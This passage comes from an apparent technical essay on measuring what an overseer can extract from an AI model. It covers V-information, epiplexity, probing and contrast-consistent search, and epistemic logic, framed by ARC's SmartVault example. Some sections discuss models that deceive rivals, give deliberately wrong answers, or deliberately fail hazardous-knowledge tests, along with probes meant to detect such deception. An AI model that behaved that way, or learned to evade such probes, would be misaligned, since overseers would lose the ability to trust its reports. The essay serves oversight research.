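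The estimates also tend to be too high because the rule that does best on a sample partly fits coincidences in it. *Ordered V-information Growth* (Ghosh and Motani, 2025) highlights this bias even for simple families such as shallow neural networks. Suppose $Y$ is a coin toss and $X$ is a unique serial number. With a family that can memorise the sample, $X$ appears to provide one bit of information about $Y$, though the true value is zero. Estimates of Shannon information have the same problem. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) relates the error for independent variables to a standard statistical distribution. In its insurance example, with three age classes and four claim sizes, the average error would be about $3/n$ nats for $n$ records.

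Ghosh and Motani correct the bias by measuring how much the family appears to gain when there is nothing to learn. They take $X'$ and $Y'$ with the same individual distributions as $X$ and $Y$, but independent of each other, and calculate

$$\hat I_\mathcal{V}(X \to Y) - \hat I_\mathcal{V}(X' \to Y').$$

This can overcorrect. A family that memorises everything gains the same amount on the real and the independent data, so the difference is zero even if $X$ determines $Y$. They therefore repeat the calculation for a series of increasingly complex families, ending with $\mathcal{V}$, and take the largest result. They prove that this gives a tighter lower bound on the true $\mathcal{V}$-information than the uncorrected estimate.

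Ethayarajh and colleagues instead train one model with the input and one without, then compare their losses on examples neither has seen, so memorising the training examples no longer helps. The result can still be too low if training doesn't find the best rule. When they trained four models for too long on a set of sentence pairs, the measured information dropped to its lowest point while accuracy fell only slightly, because the models became less certain of the right answers well before they started getting them wrong.

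### The overseer as a predictive family

To turn this into a definition of accessible information, let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of judgements an overseer can make, $X$ what the overseer sees, and $Y$ the fact in question. More time and better tools both enlarge $\mathcal{V}$. Bowman's participants, who had five minutes to read long stories, would have had a larger $\mathcal{V}$ with more time. If a tool $t$ decrypts or summarises what the overseer sees, then applying a rule $f$ to $t(x)$ is the same as applying the longer rule $f[t(x)]$ to $x$. The product in the exclusive-or example is such a tool.

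A larger family of prediction rules never predicts worse, since the old rules remain available. But usable information can fall as the family grows, because the observer may also get better at predicting without the observation. For example, an observer who can only be 99% sure of heads or 99% sure of tails loses about 3.33 bits on a fair coin it hasn't seen. Seeing the coin reduces the loss to about 0.01 bits, a gain of 3.3 bits even though the coin has only 1 bit of entropy. If the observer can also assign 50% to each side, the gain drops to just under 1 bit. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid this problem when comparing families by assuming that each family can model how often the different answers occur. The remaining loss $H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid X)$ is a safer figure than the gain for comparing overseers.

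Overseers also can't be ranked neatly from weakest to strongest. Xu and colleagues studied methods that process personal data so that a neural network can no longer recover a sensitive attribute such as race or gender. On three datasets, these methods worked well against the type of network they had trained against, but other types recovered more information about the attribute. A developer who showed that one kind of overseer can't extract a fact would have shown little about whether other kinds can.

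The theory doesn't specify how to choose $\mathcal{V}$. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice as a hypothesis about how one variable depends on the other, and say the reasons for it should come from outside the theory. Nobody can write down the set of rules for a human overseer. A trained model might serve as a stand-in, since Ethayarajh and colleagues found pointwise values agreed well with people's judgements of difficulty on some datasets. A stand-in would be less convincing for questions that people and models get wrong for different reasons.

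Optional ignorance doesn't describe people very well either. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, online research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when the answer was wrong. They evidently didn't disregard the misleading evidence, as a perfect reasoner could have. Since $\mathcal{V}$-information can't be negative, it can't represent an observation that leaves an overseer worse off on average. $\mathcal{V}$-information describes what an overseer could do with the best available rule, which may be much better than what a real person does.

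### Known answers and averages

Measuring $\mathcal{V}$-information requires examples with known values of $Y$. The SmartVault's owner has such examples for simple plans but not for plans that nobody can follow. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the estimate assumes the data used to find the best rule and the data used to score it come from the same distribution. An estimate from simple plans therefore applies only to simple plans. $\mathcal{V}$-information is still defined for the difficult plans, but nobody can measure it.

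Even a correct figure can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose the diamond is in the vault on half of all nights, and the footage is wrong on one night in a thousand, equally often in each direction. An observer who trusts the footage at 99.9% gains about 0.989 bits out of a possible 1. On a night when the footage is wrong, the pointwise value is

$$1 + \log_2 0.001 \approx -8.97 \text{ bits},$$

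but such nights are too rare to affect the average much. *Predictive Heterogeneity* (2023) defines the largest gain in predictive information that one can get by dividing the data into sub-populations. In this example, separating the nights with false footage from the rest would let the observer predict perfectly, yet it would add only about 0.011 bits, because the gain is also an average over all nights. The owner could calculate the pointwise value for a particular night only after learning where the diamond really was.

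### Rules that exist but nobody can find

The definition assumes that the observer uses the best rule in $\mathcal{V}$, or one close to it, but does not specify how the observer would find it. Finzi and colleagues criticize this omission because a computational limit on $\mathcal{V}$ restricts the time it takes to apply a rule but not the time it takes to find one.

For example, suppose that $\mathcal{V}$ contains every rule that a laptop can run in a second, and that the opponent encrypts all messages with the same RSA key. Decryption with the private key is fast, so one of the rules in $\mathcal{V}$ decrypts with that key. Under the definition, the opponent's plans are fully usable, even though the observer doesn't know which rule to apply. Xu and colleagues get a value near zero only because they restrict $\mathcal{V}$ to language-processing functions. The SmartVault's owner faces a similar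 problem, because both the honest reporter and the human simulator may be in $\mathcal{V}$, and the definition uses whichever predicts better across all plans, including those on which the owner can't tell them apart.

Finzi and colleagues proposed a related measure in January 2026 that takes account of learning. They call it epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. For data $X$, consider every program $P$ that can calculate the probability of any possible dataset, and generate samples, within a time limit $T$. The best program minimises its own length $|P|$ plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with its help:

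$$P^\star = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \Big\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big] \Big\}.$$

The epiplexity is the length of that program, $S_T(X) = |P^\star|$, and measures the structure that a time-limited learner can extract. The time-bounded entropy, $H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^\star(X)]$, is the expected number of bits needed to encode the data using the program, and measures what still looks random to that learner.

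Training counts because it adds to either the program's length or its running time. A program could contain the weights of a trained network, which would make it long, or a short description of the training run, which it would have to repeat, using up part of the time limit.

A pseudorandom number generator might stretch 256 random bits into a million bits that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. The Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, to an observer who is limited to polynomial time and doesn't know the 256 bits, such output has nearly the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity.

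They also trained language models to predict three cellular automata 48 steps ahead. The models soon learned rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern, so there was little structure or randomness to measure. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output stayed almost entirely random to them. On rule 54, which produces complex but partly predictable patterns, they kept improving slowly and the epiplexity was high. All three rules are very short programs, so the differences come from what a limited observer can learn from their output.

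Epiplexity usually grows with the computing budget, but not always. In another experiment with rule 54, models with little computation had to learn many separate patterns. Above a certain budget, working through the steps one at a time became the better approach. This takes only a short program, so epiplexity dropped abruptly. A more capable observer may therefore need to learn less. High epiplexity also doesn't mean the learner has acquired the fact an overseer cares about, because the measure doesn't depend on what the structure is about. For a particular question, the more relevant quantity is the conditional entropy $H_T(Y \mid X)$, which has the same role as $H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid X)$.

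Researchers can't search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method adds up how far the loss at each training step is above the final loss. Their more rigorous method trains a student network on data generated by a teacher network and adds up the differences between the two networks' predictions. The rigorous method typically takes two to ten times as long, and the simpler one usually gives values several times larger, but the two mostly agree on which datasets have more epiplexity. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method naturally gives a signal that takes little compute to get from each batch of data and could be used to train a model directly.

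The formal definition still leaves out some of the computation needed to find the best program. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes epiplexity as a static quantity that measures how much structure is present, regardless of how learning happens. An RSA private key, for example, is only a few thousand bits long, so for a large enough archive of messages encrypted with one key, the best program contains the key. The messages then count as mostly decodable, even if nobody can find the key. In a footnote, Finzi and colleagues mention a stricter version that would admit only the models that a given training procedure can reach from a given network design. Under that version, the private key would count only if training could find it.

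## What a restricted probe can decode

Under a probing standard, a fact is accessible if a deliberately limited classifier can learn to read it from a model's hidden states. The overseer doesn't ask the model anything, so false answers don't directly affect the result. But the overseer does need access to the model's internals and, for most methods, labelled examples.

### Running the test

Suppose the SmartVault's owner wants to know whether the predictor's hidden states contain the diamond's location. The test has five steps:

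1. Run the predictor on many plans and save the hidden state $h$ from one layer each time.
2. Label each plan with the correct answer, 1 if the diamond stays and 0 if it goes.
3. Leave the predictor unchanged and train a probe to predict the labels from the saved states. A linear probe computes $P(Y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, and training adjusts only $w$ and $b$.
4. Score the probe on plans that it didn't see in training.
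5. Compare the score with baselines, such as guessing the most common answer, or training the same probe on the raw input or on an untrained copy of the network.

Testing the same probe on an untrained network can change the conclusion drawn from its accuracy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, probed a language model after it had read a logic puzzle and before it had written anything. On the easiest true-or-false puzzles of one kind, the probe was right 81% of the time, compared with 51% on an untrained network and 50% for guessing. They conclude that the untrained baseline stays close to guessing, which is true for most of their tasks. On one multiple-choice deduction task, however, the probe scored 55% on the untrained network, where guessing would score 25%. It scored 100% on the trained network, so the network had clearly learned something, but the probe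 could do part of the task without that training.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can score highly because the hidden states already contain the property or because the probe computed it from them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the hidden states preserve everything in the input, a powerful enough probe can learn any task from those states, given enough examples. A very large probe on the SmartVault's hidden states could therefore become a second predictor.

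To measure how much a probe can do by itself, Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 and kept it fixed, so that "cat" might count as a verb wherever it appeared. These labels follow no linguistic rule, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The selectivity of a probe is

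$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one can also memorise nearly all the random labels, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, didn't reliably make them more selective. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words.

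*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether a high score on a control task always comes from the probe itself. Its probe, which works by prompting the model, scored 74% on a control task and so looked unselective, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The task's random labels depend on which word is present, and the hidden states may well encode the word's identity, so a probe can score well partly because of what the hidden states contain.

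Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would help it answer correctly when copied into another run. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than their controls.

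### Pricing the probe

Selectivity still leaves the researcher to choose a probe. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, charge for the probe's complexity instead of capping it. They imagine that Alice knows the hidden states $x_i$ and the labels $y_i$, while Bob knows only the hidden states. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She can send him a probe with weights $\theta$, then correct its errors:

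$$L = L(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the probe, and the second is the number needed to send the labels once Bob has the probe. A probe that memorises the labels makes the second term small but the first large.

In a second version, the online code, Alice never sends the probe. She sends a first block of $m$ labels without compression, both of them train the same probe on it, and she uses that probe to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. Suppose there are $K$ possible labels and $S$ blocks. If $B_j$ is the $j$-th block and $q_j$ is the probe trained on the first $j$ blocks, the total is

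$$L^{\text{online}} = m \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \, \sum_{i \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_i \mid x_i)}.$$

For example, suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels. If a probe trained on 100 of them gives the correct answer for each remaining label a probability of 90%, the total is $100 + 900 \times 0.152$, or about 237 bits. If the probe is useless until it has seen 500 labels and then does equally well, the total is about 576 bits. The second total is higher because the probe needed five times as many labels to reach the same accuracy.

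Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a large probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for the real task and 91.9% for the control task, while the description lengths were 85 kilobits for the real task and 470 for the control. On the layer below, the probe was more accurate on the control task (96.3% against 93.7%), so its selectivity was negative, but the real task still had the shorter description (163 kilobits against 267). The description lengths changed little across ten probe settings, but accuracy on the control task varied widely.

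Description length also gives a rough measure of Christiano's "last mile", the extra machinery that turns what a model represents into an answer. The online code accounts for the number of examples needed to find the rule, which usable information leaves out. But an overseer still has to decide how many bits are too many.

### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue against limiting probes at all. They take the purpose of probing to be to estimate the mutual information between the hidden state $R$ and the property $Y$. For any probe $q$,

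$$I(Y;R) \;\geq\; H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid R),$$

where $H_q(Y \mid R)$ is the probe's average log loss. The estimate falls short by exactly the amount that the probe's predictions diverge from the true probabilities. A better probe therefore always gives a better estimate, and Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between a probe that learns the task and hidden states that encode it.

In place of a control task, they use a control function $c$, which removes part of the hidden state's information. The gain is

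$$\mathcal{G} = I(Y;R) - I(Y;c(R)).$$

If $c(R)$ keeps only the identity of the word, the gain is the information that the surrounding sentence contributes. A test of BERT, a 2018 language model, on parts of speech in eleven languages found that its hidden states gave a higher information estimate than the word alone in only five. Few words are ambiguous in their part of speech, so we can learn little about the model from high accuracy on this task.

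Their argument also implies, as they accept, that probing "may not be a well grounded enterprise at all", because by the data processing inequality BERT's hidden states can't contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does. They call for a formal definition of how easy information is to extract. Hewitt and colleagues proposed one such definition, conditional probing, a year later.

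Pimentel and colleagues are right that a limited probe can only underestimate what is there, so its failure doesn't show that a fact is missing. But the SmartVault's owner can't use their measure to find out whether the predictor has done any useful work. The methods of Hewitt and Liang and of Voita and Titov can address that question because they account for how much the probe does. To find out what the predictor had already worked out, the owner should limit the probe or penalize its complexity. If the owner only wants correct answers and has labels for plans like the ones in question, the owner should use whichever probe does best on held-out plans.

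### Beyond the labels people can supply

An ordinary probe needs correct labels, which the owner lacks for complicated plans. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt introduced in *Discovering latent knowledge in language models without supervision*, does without them. It turns each question into a pair of statements, $x^+$ with the answer "yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "no". It then looks for a probe $p$ that minimises

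$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

on average. The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second rules out the easy solution of assigning 50% to everything.

A probe that outputs 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones has zero loss, but so does one that does the reverse, and so does any probe for a feature present in exactly one statement of each pair. For instance, if a character in every prompt gives an opinion on the question, a probe that outputs 1 for the statement that agrees with the character and 0 for the other also has zero loss. So does a probe for what a human evaluator would believe, provided the evaluator always accepts exactly one statement of each pair. Because the loss doesn't distinguish truth from these alternatives, training may find whichever feature is most salient.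 In experiments by Canavan and colleagues, a character's agreement made most methods much less accurate, which suggests that this is a problem in practice too.

Other label-free methods have the same weakness. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) compares a model's hidden states for the options in a multiple-choice question and finds the directions in which they vary most. The direction of greatest variation can indicate the correct option, but the researchers used labels to choose which direction to read.

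Another approach still uses labels but trains the probe only on questions that people can label. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tests this on models trained to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name is "Bob". The researchers trained probes on easy questions in Alice's contexts, then applied them to hard questions in Bob's. This mimics an overseer who has trustworthy labels only for easy questions and wants to know the truth when the model's answers are wrong and hard to check.

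The probes still tracked the correct answers in Bob's contexts, where the model's output did not. Training the probes only on easy questions made them slightly worse on hard ones. These results are encouraging, but the researchers created the errors on purpose, and each model still had to give correct answers for Alice, so it still needed to compute them. A model that was wrong in every context, or that had learned to deceive in some other way, might not need to.

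### Hidden states against outputs

Probes matter most to an overseer if hidden states contain facts that the model's outputs don't reveal. *Inside-Out* tests this with about 1,700 questions on four kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers per question, added the correct answer if it was missing, and scored every candidate. For a scoring method $S$, the model's knowledge of a question $q$ is the share of pairs of a correct answer $a$ and an incorrect answer $\tilde a$ that $S$ puts in the right order:

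$$K_q(S) = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)}{\text{number of pairs}}.$$

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. With two correct and four incorrect candidates, there were eight pairs. The probability of generating each answer put three pairs in the right order. Asking the model whether each answer was true, and reading the probability it gave to "True", got five right. A linear probe got all eight. (The probe still gave both correct answers a probability below 50%, so it ranked them well but would have rejected each one if asked about it alone.)

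The probe scored higher than every output-based method for all three main models and all four kinds of fact. On average, it scored 57% higher than the best of those methods for Gemma, 48% higher for Mistral and 14% higher for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate although the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. An overseer could use this only if the correct answer were already among the candidates. Using the probe to choose among answers the models did produce raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, while choosing by output probability raised it to 22.3%.

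The comparison also favours the hidden states because the probe was trained on labelled answers, while the output-based methods had no training. The researchers made sure the probe's training questions shared no subjects or answers with the test questions, so it can't have learned the facts themselves. But it could have learned how best to combine signals, some of which might also be available in the output.

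Studies that compare hidden states with a stronger output-based baseline find much smaller gaps. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) first built a detector from the output and then added hidden states. It reports the AUROC, which is the probability that a method ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other. Guessing gives 0.5. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On questions about whether certain identifiers exist, it raised the AUROC by only 0.002 and 0.004, but the baseline was already so good that little improvement was possible.

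*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares hidden states with features of the prompt, such as the question's category. Hidden states improved predictions of whether the model would answer correctly by at most about three percentage points, which was within the noise, and they made predictions worse on one category of obscure questions. The researchers suggest that a model need not represent whether its answer is correct, whereas its computation must encode whether to refuse, because refusing is the model's own decision.

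A gap between a probe and the model's answer can also come from a badly placed threshold. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) asked models whether evidence supported a claim. It compared their answers with probes and with the margin, which is how strongly the output favoured "yes" over "no".

| Model size | Probe (AUROC) | Margin (AUROC) | Accuracy of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
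| 0.6 billion weights | 0.964 | 0.887 | 50.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 0.989 | 0.979 | 92.3% |
| 8 billion weights | 0.989 | 0.980 | 94.3% |

The smallest model answered "yes" every time, so its answers alone gave no sign that it could tell supported claims from unsupported ones. But it favoured "yes" over "no" by a larger margin when the evidence supported the claim, and most of what the probe found could be recovered from this margin. The margin can also mislead. When the researchers replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary letters, the 4-billion model's margin fell to an AUROC of 0.03 in one arrangement, meaning it almost always ranked unsupported claims above supported ones.

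Researchers can also measure the output badly. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examined a standard software library that estimates a model's confidence from the probability of the word "True". On many questions the models were about to write something else at that point, such as the letter of an option. The score was no better than chance on one test and worse than chance on another, so a probe would look impressive by comparison.

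How much the output reveals depends on how much of it the overseer can see. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (*What do your logits know?*, 2026) gave models an image and asked for a one-word answer to a question such as whether it contained a blue sphere. Linear probes on the hidden states recovered nearly everything about the scene, including objects that the question didn't mention. The scores for "yes" and "no" contained little beyond what affected the answer. But the researchers could also recover the sphere's material and size from the scores for a larger set of possible words. An overseer with access to these scores may therefore learn much of what a probe would find about that object.

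Some of the more convincing gains from probes concern obscure facts. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear model trained on a language model's hidden states with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's text output did, especially less common ones. It often did better even without labels for the statistic in question, by learning from labels for other statistics.

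### Correct answers in networks that memorised wrong ones

In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) trained image classifiers after replacing between 20% and 100% of the training labels with random ones. The networks learned to reproduce the wrong labels and did poorly on new images. For most of these networks, however, a probe on at least one layer classified new images more accurately than the network did.

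The researchers built this probe from the same corrupted labels, with no information about which were correct. With ten classes and 60% corruption, about 46% of the cat images still have the label "cat", because a random replacement is sometimes correct, while each wrong label applies to only about 6%. A probe that summarises all the images with a given label can therefore average out many of the errors that the network memorised one by one. Ketha and Ramaswamy also used a linear probe to edit the networks' last layers, which made many of the networks more accurate without further training.

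Their results on untrained networks call for some caution. Before training, the networks' own accuracy was at chance, but the probe's was already well above it. In some early layers of one network trained on heavily corrupted labels, the probe was more accurate before training than the network ever was during it. In those layers, the probe may be using structure in the images that training had little to do with.

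### Belief states that theory predicts

For most facts, nobody knows in advance what a model's hidden states ought to contain. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, chose a case where theory gives the answer. They generated sequences of letters from hidden Markov models, simple random processes that move between states nobody sees and emit a letter at each move. The best possible predictor keeps track of a belief state, the probability of each unseen state given the letters so far. If $b_{t-1}$ is the current belief state and the letter $x_t$ arrives, the new one is

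$$b_t = \frac{b_{t-1}\,T^{(x_t)}}{b_{t-1}\,T^{(x_t)}\,\mathbf{1}},$$

where the matrix $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of emitting $x$ while moving from one state to another, and multiplying by the column of ones $\mathbf{1}$ adds up the entries.

The researchers gave six language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 such processes. They then trained linear probes on 1,000 positions to predict the belief states at 4,000 others. In the best layers, the probes explained between 83% and 99% of the variation in the belief states. When the researchers shuffled the belief states or replaced them with random ones, the probes explained almost none of the variation, so they weren't simply memorising.

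A model might track only the probabilities of the next letter, which often contain part of the belief state. Balcells and colleagues therefore calculated how much more a probe should find if the model tracked the full belief state, and the results followed this prediction across the 40 processes. In one family of processes, the belief state is a linear function of the next-letter probabilities, so the probe should find nothing extra, and the results confirmed this. Few probing studies have a control this precise. But probes for one process also decoded the belief states of related processes better than the theory predicted, so some of the information the probes found wasn't specific to the process.

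### Non-linear codes, correlated labels and new data

A linear probe can miss a fact that the hidden states contain in another form. Suppose they encode the diamond's position as two coordinates $x$ and $y$, measured in metres from its pedestal, and the owner trains a probe to tell whether the diamond is within a metre of the pedestal. The answer is yes when $x^2 + y^2 \leq 1$, and no straight line separates the inside of a circle from the outside. Linear probes could therefore recover both coordinates perfectly and still do badly on the question. Ketha and Ramaswamy's original probe was quadratic. When each probe was used at its best layers, the quadratic one was significantly more accurate than their linear probe for one type of network, but the linear one did better in other cases. An overseer who finds nothing with one kind of probe should therefore try others, but each additional kind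 raises the risk that the probe itself computes the answer.

Probes also give misleading results when the labels track something other than the intended fact. If a question has two options and the model lies, the correct answer is always the option it didn't choose, so a probe could decode the model's answer, reverse it and appear to detect hidden knowledge. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* avoids this by using more than two options. When models deliberately failed a test of hazardous knowledge, the probe identified the correct option 89% of the time, compared with a baseline of 36%.

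Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. They found that some false answers produce hidden states that largely overlap with those of true answers, so the usual detectors fail on them. Other false answers form a separate cluster and are easy to detect. A probe trained mostly on the separate cluster could score well and still miss the overlapping ones.

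In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the models tell the truth to allies and deceive rivals. With allies, the truth and what the model will say are the same, so a probe trained only on those contexts may learn either. In one version of the task, such a probe fell to 0.374 at a deep layer, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The truth was still present, since a linear probe trained on both kinds of context could recover it perfectly in the main experiment. The quirky models gave a more favourable result from similar training data, so success with Alice and Bob doesn't guarantee success elsewhere.

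A probe that has learned the right feature for one kind of question may fail on another. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites evidence that signals of truthfulness generalise poorly between datasets, and that in a dialogue between two models, one model's assertion can shift how the other represents whether a statement is true. In *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues computed the average difference between hidden states for correct and incorrect answers to 50 science questions, and used this direction to choose answers. On other science questions, it beat the output probabilities of three small models by 10 to 22 percentage points. The same direction did 11 to 27 points worse than output probabilities on a test of choosing the most natural continuation of a passage.

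Changing the format removed the benefit. Armstrong and colleagues had calibrated the direction on short answers. When they used it to choose among five longer, model-written answers to trivia questions, accuracy fell by 0.7 points, although always choosing the best answer would have raised it by 10.7 points.

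## Represented knowledge and merely computable knowledge

When a probe reads the diamond's location from a predictor's hidden states, the predictor may have already computed the location, or the probe may have computed it from other information in those states. This leaves every definition of accessible information ambiguous about whether a model knows everything someone could calculate from its contents or only what its own computation tracks.

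Suppose three systems store information about 8,051, which is the product of the primes 83 and 97. The first stores only 8,051. The second also stores 7,872, the count of whole numbers up to 8,051 that share no factor with it except 1. The third has computed the two primes and stores them. In Shannon's sense, all three contain complete information about the primes, because a number determines its prime factors.

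Anyone who reads the memory that holds the primes has nothing left to do. The memory that holds 7,872 leaves a short calculation. If $N = pq$, the stored count is

$$(p-1)(q-1) = N - (p+q) + 1,$$

so the primes add up to $8{,}051 - 7{,}872 + 1 = 180$. Each is therefore the same distance $d$ from 90, and $90^2 - d^2 = 8{,}051$ gives $d = 7$. A computer can do this almost instantly even for enormous primes. The memory that holds only the product leaves the whole job of factoring, which is easy for 8,051 but impractical if the primes are large enough. Its reader is no better off than somebody who had simply been told the number.

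### Who does the calculation

Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, usually follows Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 proposal that an agent knows a statement if it is true in every world the agent considers possible. Since 8,051 equals 83 × 97 in every possible world, every agent knows this by this definition, including a thermostat if it is treated as an agent. More generally, agents know all logical truths and everything that follows from what they know. Hintikka called this the problem of logical omniscience.

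Halpern, Moses and Vardi (1994) point out in *Algorithmic Knowledge* that, in many kinds of analysis, it does no harm to assume that agents know all the logical consequences of what they know. In these analyses, a system's designer ascribes knowledge to the agents without assuming that they compute it. A designer can reason this way about what a message implies for the computer that receives it, but an overseer who needs an answer from a model can't rely on knowledge that the model may not compute.

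Their alternative gives each agent an algorithm for working out what it knows. The algorithm runs on the agent's own information and answers "yes", "no" or "don't know", and the agent knows a statement in this sense if the answer is "yes". The system that stores only the product then knows the primes only if its own algorithm can find them, without any computation by the reader. But a neural network has no labelled part that answers questions about what it knows. If a reporter trained later counts as the network's algorithm, then any calculation the reporter learned to do also counts as part of that algorithm.

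The cognitive scientist David Kirsh instead treated explicitness as a matter of degree. In his account, how explicit information is to a given creature depends on how much computation that creature needs to extract it from the representation. The numeral "5" is more explicit about the number five than "the fifth root of 3,125", and "the seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125" is less explicit still. Someone who has memorised the powers of five can recall the answer without calculating it, so the same expression can be explicit for one reader and implicit for another. Putting information into words doesn't always make it explicit. "Police police police police police" is a grammatical English sentence, but most people can't readily work out what it means.

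A system can also depend on a fact that it doesn't encode anywhere. David Marr argued that to recover an object's shape from its motion, the visual system must assume that objects are rigid. Perhaps nothing in the brain represents this assumption. The visual system's procedure gives the right shape if the object is rigid, and may produce an illusion if it isn't. Natural selection favoured such procedures because they succeed in a world of mostly rigid objects.

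Cryptographers needed a definition of knowledge that works even when a machine won't reveal its secret. Under their definition, a machine knows a secret if an efficient program, called an extractor, can obtain the secret by running the machine and restarting it as often as necessary. Suppose a machine can find square roots in arithmetic that wraps around at 8,051. The extractor picks a random number, say 90, and squares it to get 8,100, which wraps around to 49. It then has the machine find a square root of 49.

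Four numbers have this square: 7, 90, 7,961 and 8,044. The extractor started from 90, but the machine can't determine this from the square. If the machine returns 7, the extractor subtracts and gets $90 - 7 = 83$, one of the primes. If it returns 8,044, the difference from 90 is a multiple of 97, and the extractor can quickly compute the factor that this difference shares with 8,051. The other two answers don't reveal a factor. Each attempt with a fresh random number therefore has about a one-in-two chance of success, and ten attempts all fail about once in a thousand times.

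A machine can count as knowing a product's two prime factors even if neither appears in its memory. A machine that stores only the product does not, because access to it wouldn't help an extractor find them. The extractor may do any efficient computation, but the machine must supply whatever the extractor couldn't have computed alone.

The usual formal version also covers machines that only sometimes succeed. Suppose a machine passes a test of its knowledge on problem $x$ with probability $s(x)$, and $\kappa(x)$ is the probability of passing that the definition tolerates without any knowledge. Whenever $s(x)$ is larger, the extractor must find the secret in an expected number of steps of at most

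$$\frac{\text{poly}(|x|)}{s(x) - \kappa(x)},$$

where $\text{poly}(|x|)$ is a polynomial in the length of the problem. The same extractor has to work for every problem. Otherwise, a program that just prints "83 and 97" would be an extractor for 8,051, and every machine would know its factors.

For very large primes, the four accounts give these verdicts:

| Account | Product only | Product and count | Primes | What the reader may calculate |
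|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible worlds | Knows | Knows | Knows | Anything |
| Algorithmic knowledge | Only if its own algorithm can factor | Only if its own algorithm finishes the calculation | Knows, if its algorithm looks them up | Nothing |
| Kirsh's measure | Deeply implicit | Nearly explicit | Explicit | Anything, but more calculation means less explicit |
| Extractors | Doesn't know | Knows | Knows | Anything efficient |

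Extraction might help with oversight because an overseer can also rerun a network as often as necessary. But the proof that this extractor works depends on the arithmetic of square roots, and nobody has a comparable proof that connects a predictor's responses to its estimate of where the diamond is.

### ARC's tests for "the model knew"

To judge whether a proposed training method fails, Christiano and colleagues need to recognise cases in which a model gave one answer but knew that another was better. They list seven informal tests, and treat a case that clearly passes all seven as compelling evidence against the method. They don't claim that a model must pass every test to know something, and they allow that it might pass them all and intuitively still not know.

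The question itself must pass three tests. It must be unambiguously about something in the real world, its two answers must be far apart, and the fact in question must have observable effects that people roughly understand. "Is the diamond on its pedestal?" easily passes. For contrast, Christiano and colleagues imagine overseers who think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and an AI that knows about viruses. They would like the AI to report miasma if ten people at a party caught flu, but not if someone had poisoned them. Still, they would never treat a question about miasma as a compelling test case, because the overseers' idea of it is too vague to settle the right answer.

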